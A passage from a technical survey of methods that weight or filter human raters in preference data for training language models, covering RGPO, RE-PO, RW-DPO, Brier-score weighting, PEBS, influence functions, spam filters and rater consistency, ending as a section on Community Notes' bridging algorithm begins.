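| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 | 38.8 | 47.6 | 48.2 |

RGPO raised all twelve win rates, but outside SimPO the gains were at most about three points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, RGPO slightly lowered two of the twelve scores. The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%.

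#### What produces the gain

An ablation, which removes one component at a time, shows that RGPO's estimated labels improve results more than its loss weights do. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the adjusted win rate was 35.6% without RGPO, 35.8% with only the loss weights, 37.5% with only the estimated labels, and 38.3% with both.

The estimated labels include many more ties than a simple vote produces. On MultiPref, about 29% of the pairs became ties, compared with 12% under the simple vote. On HelpSteer2, the share was about 32%, also compared with 12%. RGPO therefore trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs than the baseline. Each pass through the data took about 19% less time, almost entirely because the dataset was smaller, though Huang and colleagues credit the method with more efficient training.

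Dropping a pair discounts it completely, so this step probably changes the learned objective more than the loss weights do. It also affects some subjects more than others. The researchers give a question about a fractal as an example of a high-agreement pair, and a request for ways to keep food warm as an example of a low-agreement pair. They regard the low-agreement pairs as noise, but Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement in MultiPref to matters such as length and format, so many of the dropped pairs may record real differences in taste.

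The experiments don't show whether the reliability scores were necessary for the improvement. Huang and colleagues found that RGPO did better than a filter that removed judgments whose raters had said they were unsure, but the filter removed only 4% of the judgments. A closer test would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the narrowest margins in an unweighted vote.

Win rates also varied with λ, from 36.1% to 39.1% for values between 0.5 and 3, a spread as large as RGPO's gain. The highest win rate came from λ = 3, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66. Using 1 − H itself as the weight gave no gain over plain DPO. The last two results are further evidence that the loss weights contribute little.

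### The model in training as the reference

The Dawid-Skene step needs several votes on the same pair, which most preference datasets lack. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by checking each label against the language model it trains. Its likelihood is the CrowdBT formula, with the rewards implied by the language model in place of a separate reward for each item.

Let p be the model's current probability for the choice that the rater made, and η the rater's score. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is correct:

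w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

In log-odds, w is simply the sum of p and η, so the model acts as one more rater. The method trains on a mixture of the recorded choice, with weight w, and the opposite choice, with weight 1 − w:

loss = −w · log p − (1 − w) · log(1 − p).

A rater's new score is the average w of their labels. In practice, RE-PO updates the score after every batch, with 90% of the new value coming from the old score. For a rater with η = 0.9, the update works like this:

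| Model's probability for the rater's choice | w | Strength of the correction, RE-PO | Strength, plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

Plain DPO updates the model most on the labels that contradict it most, while RE-PO nearly ignores those labels. In the DPO version of RE-PO, a label reverses the direction of training only when the rater's score η has fallen below 0.5. Cao and colleagues write that a low w reverses it, but w is greater than p whenever η is above 0.5, so each step still moves the model toward the rater's choice, if only slightly.

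In the main experiments, the datasets did not identify raters, so the researchers assigned every label to one virtual rater. Any difference in weight between two labels then came entirely from the language model. The adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Mistral's win rate reached only about 31% when η started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of eight comparisons.

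On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated a separate reliability score for each of the 227 raters. The win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. RE-PO also helped with a single virtual rater, so these gains don't show how much the individual scores contributed.

To check the scores themselves, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's preferences as correct and flipped random labels for one or two simulated raters. The estimated scores closely followed the raters' actual agreement with GPT-4o. Random flips are the easiest errors to detect because they don't form a pattern the model can learn.

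#### A weight for each comparison

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own weight w and does not model raters. Its method, RW-DPO, sets the probability of the recorded choice to wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is the probability under ordinary DPO. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 reverses the preference. Because the method could discount any label by lowering its weight, a penalty keeps each weight at 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label.

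RW-DPO first trains an ordinary DPO model on all the labels. It divides each reward difference by a measure of the typical spread and converts the result into an agreement m between −1 and 1, which is negative when the model favors the response that the rater rejected. The weight is 1 if m is zero or positive. Otherwise it is

w = min(1, s(1 − m) / (2|m|(1 + s))),

where s is the strength of the penalty, which weakens as w falls. The method then trains the model again with the new weights and repeats the process.

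In the language-model experiments, a label lost weight only if the model contradicted it by more than 0.85 units of spread. With those settings, the weight of a label contradicted by 2 units starts at 0.66 and settles at about 0.64, and even the most extreme contradiction leaves a weight of about 0.54. Every label therefore still trained the model toward the rater's choice, though other settings can reverse that direction.

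#### What one annotation can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method with one label per comparison. Suppose the true reward difference is d, flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, and the method even knows the true rewards. The lowest possible chance of misjudging whether someone flipped the label is

1/(1 + e^|d|).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful rater picks the worse of two responses with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the difference in their rewards. This probability is 27% when d is 1 and 5% when d is 3, and no method can tell such a choice from a flipped label. To identify every flip among n comparisons, all the reward differences must be at least on the order of log n. For 20,000 comparisons, that is a difference of about 10, at which careful raters would choose the same response 99.995% of the time.

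Few pairs of chatbot answers are so lopsided. When a single label isn't enough to tell whether a rater made a mistake, the rater's other labels can help, since someone who has made many clear mistakes elsewhere is more likely to have made one here. RW-DPO doesn't use that information, but it also doesn't require rater identities.

#### Random and systematic errors

In simulations where flips affected only clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. It did much worse when flips depended on a feature of the responses unrelated to the true preference. The learned preference direction was about 9 degrees off with correct labels, but with these flips it was 34 degrees off for plain DPO and 32 for RW-DPO, and the other methods did no better. The proof that RW-DPO recovers the right direction assumes that the direction from the first DPO fit is already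 roughly right, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such flips can break this assumption.

They also trained a language model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, after flipping some labels at random. They used a reward model to compare its outputs with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO is an earlier method that also corrects individual labels.

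| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO maintained its win rate despite the flipped labels, but it flagged only about 30% of them, and at least half of its flags were wrong. It also beat plain DPO on data with no flipped labels, so part of its advantage must come from something other than finding errors, perhaps from weakening the training signal on labels the model predicts are unlikely. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the unreliable labels.

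### When early errors define who is reliable

Scoring raters with the model being trained is circular, which can amplify a small initial lean. Suppose a model initially gives detailed answers an 80% chance of beating concise ones. Rater D always picks the detailed answer, rater C always picks the concise one, and both start with a score of 0.9. After one round of RE-PO's score update, D's score is 0.97 and C's is 0.69. If the model stays the same, C's score falls to 0.36 in the second round and 0.12 in the third. From the second round on, the method counts C's votes for concise answers as evidence for detailed ones.

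This happens because each round adds the model's prediction to the score again, as if it were new evidence. In real training the model changes too, and at first C's surprising votes change it more than D's expected ones. If the model updates quickly relative to the scores, it may return to even odds before C loses credibility. The outcome can therefore depend on the relative speed of the two updates, which is unrelated to which rater is right.

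Cao and colleagues prove that their reliability scores converge to the raters' true reliability, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. Their experiments showed no such failure, which they attribute to starting from models with good instruction training. Starting from such a model is reasonable protection against gross errors but helps less with differences in taste. The model may already have learned the preferences of earlier raters, which would put new raters with different preferences at a disadvantage.

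RW-DPO trains its first model on all the labels equally, so it tends to give less weight to raters who don't share the majority's biases, as EM does when it starts from the majority vote. Retraining on the new weights can strengthen this tendency. A developer could check for it by scoring each rater with a model trained only on other raters' labels, or by starting from two models trained to prefer different kinds of responses and seeing whether the same raters score highest.

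### Outcomes that arrive later

An external outcome would break the circle. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a system that works in rounds, for instance weekly. Each rater states a probability that the first response is better, and the developer trains on the weighted average. After deployment, the developer learns which response was preferred, recorded as 1 or 0, and updates each rater's weight:

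new weight = old weight · (1 − α · average of (stated probability − outcome)²).

The term in parentheses on the right is the Brier score. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended step size α is 0.12. A rater with a mean Brier score of 0.1 then has 1.3 times the weight of one with 0.3 after ten rounds, and 12 times the weight after 100. If the developer then switches to a different source of outcomes and the two raters' scores swap, their weights will take another 100 rounds to become equal again. A developer who changes the accuracy rule partway through may therefore want to reset the weights.

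#### Truthful reports

Because the Brier score is proper, raters maximize their expected weight by reporting the probability they believe. Many similar rules lack this property. A follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), gives the example of a rule that assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to other reports within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. Under this rule, a rater who believes the probability is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80%.

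Hedge, a standard algorithm that multiplies each rater's weight by e^(−α · Brier score), rewards exaggeration, and more so when the step size α is larger. A rater who believes in an 80% chance does best to state 90% if α is 1, but only 81% if α is 0.12.

Weights based on EM have a more serious problem. Hao and Duan argue that raters can look reliable under EM by giving the answer they expect most raters to give, whatever they think themselves.

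The truthfulness proof covers raters who care only about their total weight. But Hao and Duan motivate the problem by describing raters who want to pull the model toward their own preferences. Such a rater might exaggerate on one pair that matters to them, even if it lowers their weight later.

#### Regret

The other main result bounds the system's regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. With N raters and T rounds, regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). This bound grows more slowly than T, so regret per round shrinks toward zero. With a plain average of the raters' reports, regret per round need not shrink.

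The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With five raters, the bound after 100 rounds is 0.27 per round, which is more than the squared error of always answering 50% (0.25). After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.027. Actual performance can be much better than the bound. In a simulation with one accurate rater and four poor ones, the accurate rater had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds.

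#### Where the outcome comes from

In the 2024 version, the realized preference comes from customers' experience with the deployed model. Hao and Duan do not say how a developer would turn that experience into one answer per pair, and their simulation draws the outcomes at random. As with any proper score, raters would do best by predicting the outcome, in this case the reactions of whichever customers the developer happens to record.

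The 2026 version takes its reference labels from physical measurements instead of customers. Raters judge which of two statements about traffic is right, and road-sensor data later shows which one was. In another application, they judge whether a radio channel is free. These reference labels are much more reliable, but the questions are no longer about preferences.

The follow-up also allows for faulty measurements. If the record is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of everything else, a rater's best report differs from their belief by at most ε, and average regret rises by at most 2ε. Sensor faults may fit this description, but customer feedback that comes mostly from one kind of user does not, because its errors are all in the same direction.

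### Correcting a rater's scale

Some apparent disagreement comes from how people use a rating scale. One rater may give two responses 60 and 80 out of 100, and another may give them 20 and 40. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits without discounting anyone. The method fits a line for each rater,

rating = slope · reward + offset,

where the reward comes from a model trained on everyone's preferences. It then shrinks each slope and offset toward the population average. If τ² is the true variance between raters and V the sampling error of one rater's estimate, the rater's own value gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V) and the average gets the rest.

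Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of scores from people in 75 countries. The typical error in predicting a rater's held-out scores fell from 25.5 points with a single line for all raters to 23.3 with PEBS, a reduction of 8.58%. Using a separate line for each rater without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7 points. Demographic group averages could not have replaced the individual corrections, because only one of six demographic traits, gender, had a statistically clear effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

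PEBS does not change which response it predicts a rater will prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which cancel when the same rater compares two responses. This leaves only the slope, which plays the same role as the multiplier in Shejole and colleagues' formula. On MultiPref, where raters compare responses instead of scoring them on a continuous scale, the error fell by only 0.47%.

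The correction made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage does the most harm to people with unusual habits and few ratings, and Raj recommends auditing minority raters when decisions depend on them. Because the method also keeps the shared reward model as its reference, a rater who ranks responses very differently from the pool will get a slope near zero, which looks like indifference even if the rater has strong preferences.

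### How a new accuracy rule would enter each method

In some of these methods, it is clear where a developer would add a new accuracy rule, such as a different set of outcomes. In others, the developer would have to fix some labels in advance or start from a different model.

| Method | Reference label | Form of the weight | What a change of rule would alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdBT | Rewards fitted to everyone's choices | Score η per rater, inside the likelihood | Fixing trusted raters' scores at 1 would pull the rewards toward them, and then everyone else's scores |
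| Teacher selection | Whatever the developer used to measure β | Multiplier β per rater | Whom the system asks, and the size of the learned reward differences |
| RGPO | Hidden label inferred from the votes | Zero for inferred ties, 0.50 to 0.88 for other pairs | Mostly which pairs count as ties and which response counts as better |
| RE-PO | Prediction of the model in training | Probability w per label, averaged into a score per rater | A different starting model could change which raters gain influence |
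| RW-DPO | Prediction of a model first trained on all labels | Weight per comparison, no rater score | A different first fit would change which labels lose weight |
| Online weighting | Later outcome, such as customer reactions or sensor data | Weight per rater that shrinks with squared error | Little at first, because old weights fade over many rounds |
| PEBS | Score from a shared reward model | Slope and offset per rater, no discount | Predicted ratings, but the order of responses only if the shared model changes |

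## Measured effects of changing who counts as reliable

A developer can measure much of a new accuracy rule's effect before training anything. The judgments stay the same, so the developer only needs to compute the raters' scores, weights and combined labels under both the old and new rules. The table shows the results for the five raters from the section on scoring rules, calculated using log-odds weights with add-one smoothing.

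| | Accuracy means matching the majority | Accuracy means matching the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of P, Q, R, S, T | 2.20, 1.39, 1.39, 0, 0.41 | 0.41, 0, 0, 1.39, 0.85 |
| Share of the weight held by P, Q and R | 92% | 15% |
| Effective number of raters | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Labels from the weighted vote | 11111000 | 11011111 |
| Labels that match the expert's | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Rank correlation measures how closely two rules agree on the order of the raters. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Here it is −0.68. Scores based on few items are noisy, so even the same rule applied to two random halves of the data gives a correlation below 1. The correlation between the halves is a sensible benchmark for the correlation between two rules.

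The effective number of raters, used earlier for expert panels, is (Σw)²/Σw² when the weights don't add up to 1. It can hide a dominant rater. Under the expert rule, the effective number is 2.5, but S's weight of 1.39 is larger than everyone else's combined (1.25), so S alone decides all eight comparisons.

Four of the eight labels flip. One is comparison 3, where the expert rule introduces an error even though the expert and the majority both chose the first response. Flips are the right thing to count if the developer trains on combined labels. If the weights go into the training loss instead, the learned reward can change without any label flipping, so each group's share of the weight is more informative.

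In the table, the expert's labels both determined the weights and served as the trusted set for measuring accuracy, so a fair comparison of the rules needs new labels. If those come from the same expert, they will still tend to favor the expert's rule, so the test can't show whether the expert was the right person to trust.

### Ranking stability

Developers also use human judgments to rank AI systems, and a ranking can change with the raters. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems using all the raters, then again using a random subset, and compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A method's stability is its average tau over many subsets.

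Their own method fits a Dawid-Skene model but keeps the model's uncertainty. A response with a 70% chance of being correct, 20% of being partly correct and 10% of being wrong earns 0.8 points, whereas a method that picks the most probable label would give it 1.

STABLEVAL was tested on MT-Bench, in which 65 raters judged six chatbots and pairs of raters agreed only 53% of the time. Across random subsets of raters, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.26 with majority voting, 0.22 with ordinary Dawid-Skene and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all raters included, switching from majority voting to STABLEVAL moved scores by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but no chatbot changed rank. Counting ties as wins did swap the top two, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose scores were nearly equal.

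Five of six systems changed rank on a set of medical summaries, but the set had only 39 summaries, all rated by the same two raters. Two raters are too few to determine a Dawid-Skene model without priors.

Subsampling tests how rankings respond to a change of raters. To test a change of rule, a developer would keep all the raters and compute tau between the rankings the two rules produce. A high tau is weak evidence that the rule doesn't matter for training, because each system's score averages over many responses, and shifts on individual pairs can cancel out. A stable method also isn't necessarily a good one, since a method that always ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

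### Tracing a reward model's behavior to raters

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. The influence of comparison i is

I_i = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i,

where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the comparison's own loss, which shows how it pushes the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, or curvature, of the average training loss and measures how strongly the training data resist such a push. L_val is the loss on a small validation set of trusted comparisons. A positive influence means that giving the comparison more weight would make the model worse on that set.

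Min and colleagues score single comparisons, but the step to raters is only addition. If a new rule changes rater j's weight by Δw_j, the predicted change in validation loss is

(1/n) Σ_j Δw_j · (sum of I_i over rater j's comparisons),

where n is the number of training comparisons. A developer can also replace L_val with the reward difference between two particular responses, to see which raters make the model prefer one of them.

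The estimate is accurate only for small changes. In the earlier example of two groups who disagree about A and B, halving the smaller group's weight gives a predicted reward gap of +0.24 and a true gap of +0.30. Removing the group gives a predicted gap of +0.48 and a true gap of +0.85.

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and flipped 6.6% of the labels so that they favored the longer response. With a validation set in which the better responses were short, influence scores separated flipped from unflipped labels with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. When they flipped labels to favor flattering responses instead, the AUC was 0.71. When the validation set came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for the length test fell to 0.62.

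To look for errors in the original data, people then rechecked the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence scores. They judged 47 labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 pairs tied. In a random 100 comparisons, they found 13 wrong labels. A rater can have a harmful influence without making a mistake because the influence score measures how much a label conflicts with the validation set. Whoever chooses that set therefore also decides which labels count as accurate.

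### Spam filters and dissent

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether common reliability scores identify careless raters or merely unusual ones. The test required datasets that still included answers from spammers who had been identified by other means. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified.

| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
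| Task | Judging whether conversations with an AI are safe | Giving opinions about crowdwork |
| Items | 350, on a 3-point scale | 16, on a 7-point scale |
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Labeled as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

Every rater answered every item. The data collectors had identified spammers by combining evidence such as attention checks, time records and manual review. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by each of three scores, removed more and more of the lowest-ranked raters, and compared the remaining answers with those of the known non-spammers.

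#### How the three scores work

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, introduced a relative of the Dawid-Skene model. MACE assumes that on each item, a rater either gives the correct answer or spams:

P(rater j answers a) = θ_j · [1 if a is correct, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) · ζ_j(a).

Here θ_j is the rater's competence, used as the reliability score, and ζ_j is the mix of answers the rater gives when spamming. The model estimates both along with the correct answers. It assumes that every sincere answer matches the "correct" one, so it treats any answer that differs as spamming.

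CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying their average similarity to each of the other raters by their similarity to the other raters' combined answers. Disagreement counts for less on items that divide many people, and raters with high scores count for more. Because the scores depend on one another, the method recalculates them until they settle. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) explains that this design is meant to stop poor raters from making clear items look ambiguous and to avoid penalizing good raters for disagreeing on ambiguous items.

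Suppose six colleagues answer "no" on every item, three answer "yes" and one answers "unsure". Before any adjustment for colleagues' scores, a rater who always sides with the six scores 0.60 × 0.88 = 0.53, and one who always sides with the three scores 0.30 × 0.44 = 0.13. The discount for ambiguity applies equally to both, so it doesn't help the second rater. If a developer used these scores as weights, the second rater would have a quarter of the first rater's influence.

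The third score was average pairwise Cohen's kappa, as in the section on scoring rules.

#### What the filters removed

Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing anyone else subtracts one, so a filter beats removing no one only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the MTurk survey, none of the three scores met this condition at any cutoff. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE met it while they removed fewer than 10% of raters, but CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing no one. The best results came from removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters, which is at most five people on DICES-350, where there were 19 spammers.

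Fleisig and colleagues found that CrowdTruth removed dissent the fastest. The entropy of the answers to each item, which is zero if everyone agrees and rises as opinions spread out, fell quickly under CrowdTruth and more slowly under MACE and kappa. CrowdTruth also reduced the standard deviation of the answers in both datasets, while the other two did so only in the MTurk survey. CrowdTruth probably differs from kappa because it does not correct for chance agreement, so it favors people who mostly give the most common answer over those who often give rarer ones.

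Removing people who click at random may explain part of the fall in entropy, but not all of it, because under every score the average answers eventually moved away from those of the known non-spammers. On the MTurk survey they barely moved until a filter had removed about 5% of raters, and on DICES-350 they moved much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other scores. The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters. Some of the few lowest-scoring raters gave answers that are hard to defend, but above them spammers and honest raters have similar scores.

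#### Why the spammers escaped

Most real spammers answered in much the same pattern as everyone else. The minority who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of honest raters.

To see why this matters, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. All three scores worked well against spammers who answered at random. Against spammers who always gave the commonest answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. In the example above, someone who always answers "no" without reading agrees with 60% of colleagues, while someone who reads carefully and answers in the same proportions as the group agrees with only 46%. (Kappa's failure is odd, because a rater who never varies has a kappa of zero with anyone who does. Between two such raters kappa is 0/0, so the result may depend on how the software treated those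 pairs.)

MACE found all of these spammers on DICES-350 but did no better than the other methods on the MTurk survey. The same answer was the most common one for most survey questions, so the spammers nearly always matched MACE's estimate of the correct answer.

These results come from only two datasets, and some of the spam labels may be wrong. Neither task asked people to compare two responses. In such a task, if a developer shuffles the order of the responses, someone who always clicks on the first one will agree with others no more often than chance, which gives them a low agreement score. But someone who always picks the longer response can still look reliable.

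### Consistent and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues divided raters by consistency instead of agreement, and found that the two halves disagreed about what is harmful. They defined inconsistency differently for different results, and the best-known numbers are based on the least direct definition.

In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100. Some gave conflicting ratings, meaning that the same person scored nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One rater, for example, gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The main analysis has 136 conflicts among 683 pairs of ratings (20%), while a wider count in the appendix has 24,138 among 43,933 (55%), so the conflict rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

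PluriHarms contains harm ratings of prompts, also out of 100, from 100 people. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings. By the 15-point standard, 36% of these comparisons were inconsistent. But there were only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was worse than the other. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of comparisons were inconsistent.

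#### The 13-point gap

To compare whole raters, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and computed

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same rater's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters above it, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so inconsistency is not neutral noise.

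A perfectly consistent rater can look inconsistent by this ratio. Suppose a rater sees five prompts about weapons, from mild to extreme, and five harmless ones. A strict rater gives all five weapons prompts 90 and the rest 10. A lenient rater gives 90 only to the three most extreme prompts and 10 to the rest. Both would repeat every score if asked again, and neither scores a milder prompt above a more extreme one. But the strict rater's ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is about 1.3, because the lenient rater's cutoff falls within the weapons theme. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the definition. A developer who filtered by this ratio would remove lenient raters, whether or not they were careless.

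#### The flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In their discussion, they describe this as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but according to the appendix, they split the raters at the median, which removes about half of all raters. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

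These counts are hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 18.6%. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts. If there were about 150 prompts, the headline figure matches the two counts combined, and keeping the more consistent half flipped only about 11%. The researchers report no comparison with removing a random half, which would also flip some labels when only five people vote and the result is close.

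The results still show that a defensible rule can change safety labels without any new judgments. They don't support a natural cutoff, because the ratios varied smoothly across raters, with no separate cluster of bad ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation.

### Does filtering mostly remove noise?

A developer can reply that most of the dissent a filter removes is error, and the evidence supports this for questions with right answers. Hovy and colleagues found that MACE recovered correct labels considerably better than standard baselines. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) mixed human comparisons with ones that a chatbot-rating site had flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs. The flagged data could make the reward model worse, but weights tuned to a small trusted dataset repaired the damage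 in almost all cases.

The case is weaker for ordinary preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that uses a reward model to keep or reverse preference labels. People agreed with 69% to 72% of the labels it kept and with 57% to 61% of its reversals. Agreement so close to 50% on the reversals suggests that many of those pairs were contested rather than mislabeled.

*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the harm dataset, found that methods that took account of the individual predicted people's ratings significantly better than methods that predicted a consensus. Random errors also should not vary predictably with the rater, so some of the disagreement about harm must be systematic. It could still be bias, but gathering more votes would not remove it.

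Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that low-ranked raters can be dismissed as noise only at the very bottom of the ranking. A developer can check a filter by measuring how often the people it removes agree with each other. Raters who click at random will agree at chance level. If the removed raters agree well above chance and vary their answers from item to item, the filter has probably removed a group with its own standard.

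### The missing retraining experiment

All of these studies measure changes in scores, labels or validation loss. To find out how a new rule affects a trained model, someone would have to keep the judgments fixed, change only the rule that scores the raters, and retrain. No published experiment appears to do this.

Driss and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of changing who counts as reliable. They trained reward models on a fixed set of comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and learned a weight for each comparison. They compared two versions that differed only in the goal of the weights. One aimed to predict individual preferences in a target dataset, and the other aimed to rank chatbots in the same order as human votes do. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.54 without weights, 0.57 with weights for individual preferences and 0.63 with weights for ranking.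 In nine further tests on chatbots left out of training, the median correlations were 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95, respectively.

Changing what counts as success can thus alter a reward model even when every judgment stays the same. But a new accuracy rule could have a much smaller effect than Driss and colleagues found, because they could set each comparison's weight separately, whereas a reliability score gives all of one person's comparisons the same weight.

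Huang and colleagues kept the votes fixed and retrained after replacing majority labels with Dawid-Skene estimates. However, the new labels also turned many more pairs into ties, which dropped out of training. The results are win rates, which show whether an AI judge rated the answers higher but not which of the model's preferences had changed.

Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of the same 227 MultiPref raters twice, using Llama and Mistral as reference models. The scores were usually somewhat less spread out with Llama, so the choice of reference model affects them. But the histograms of the scores do not show whether the same raters scored low with both models, and the two trained systems differ in more than the raters' scores.

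A simulation by Min and colleagues suggests that large changes in labels may not produce equally large changes in a model. A simulated novice and a simulated expert judged responses by the same four qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, but weighted them differently. After the researchers used influence scores to adjust the novice's weights, agreement with the expert's labels rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of a reward model trained on the novice's labels rose by only 2.2%. Because the simulation changed the novice's judgments, it doesn't test a new definition of rater accuracy.

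MultiPref already has the data for a proper test, because it identifies its raters and includes both ordinary annotators and domain experts. A researcher could score each rater once against the experts and once against the majority, convert both sets of scores into weights with the same formula, and train several reward models on each set. The comparison should include pairs on which raters disagree and pairs on which they agree, because the theory predicts large shifts only where they disagree. As a control, the researcher should also shuffle each set of weights among the raters at random. If the shuffled weights change the model just as much, the cause is how unequal the weights are, not which raters get more weight.

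Without such a test, it is unknown whether the effect of the label flips Ghafouri and colleagues found would disappear, stay small or grow during training. A reward model fits all its pairs with shared parameters, so it may smooth over scattered flips. But a few hundred flips that all favor longer answers could teach the model a general preference for length, which reinforcement learning would then apply to prompts that no rater saw.

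## Community Notes before and after its rules changed

The studies in the previous section mostly hold the judgments fixed, but raters who know how they are scored may start to judge differently. This could happen on Community Notes, the large fact-checking program run by X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. The program began in 2021 as Birdwatch. About 1.4 million people had written or rated a note by June 2026, according to an updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). X has changed the rules several times, and it publishes the ratings and the code.

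### The rating model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm. It codes ratings as numbers, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. The product of f_u and f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of that scale.

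The algorithm chooses the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n as on the factors, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible. A note therefore gets a high i_n only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful, which is why researchers call this a bridging algorithm. A note with an i_n of at least 0.40 counts as helpful and appears publicly. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and one in between needs more ratings.

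Until early 2022 the program used a majority rule instead. A note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, and as not helpful if at most 29% were. To compare the rules, suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp with f_u = 1 and 20% to another with f_u = −1. Let μ + i_u be 0.3 for everyone, and ignore the penalties.

| | One-sided note | Broadly liked note |
|---|---|---|
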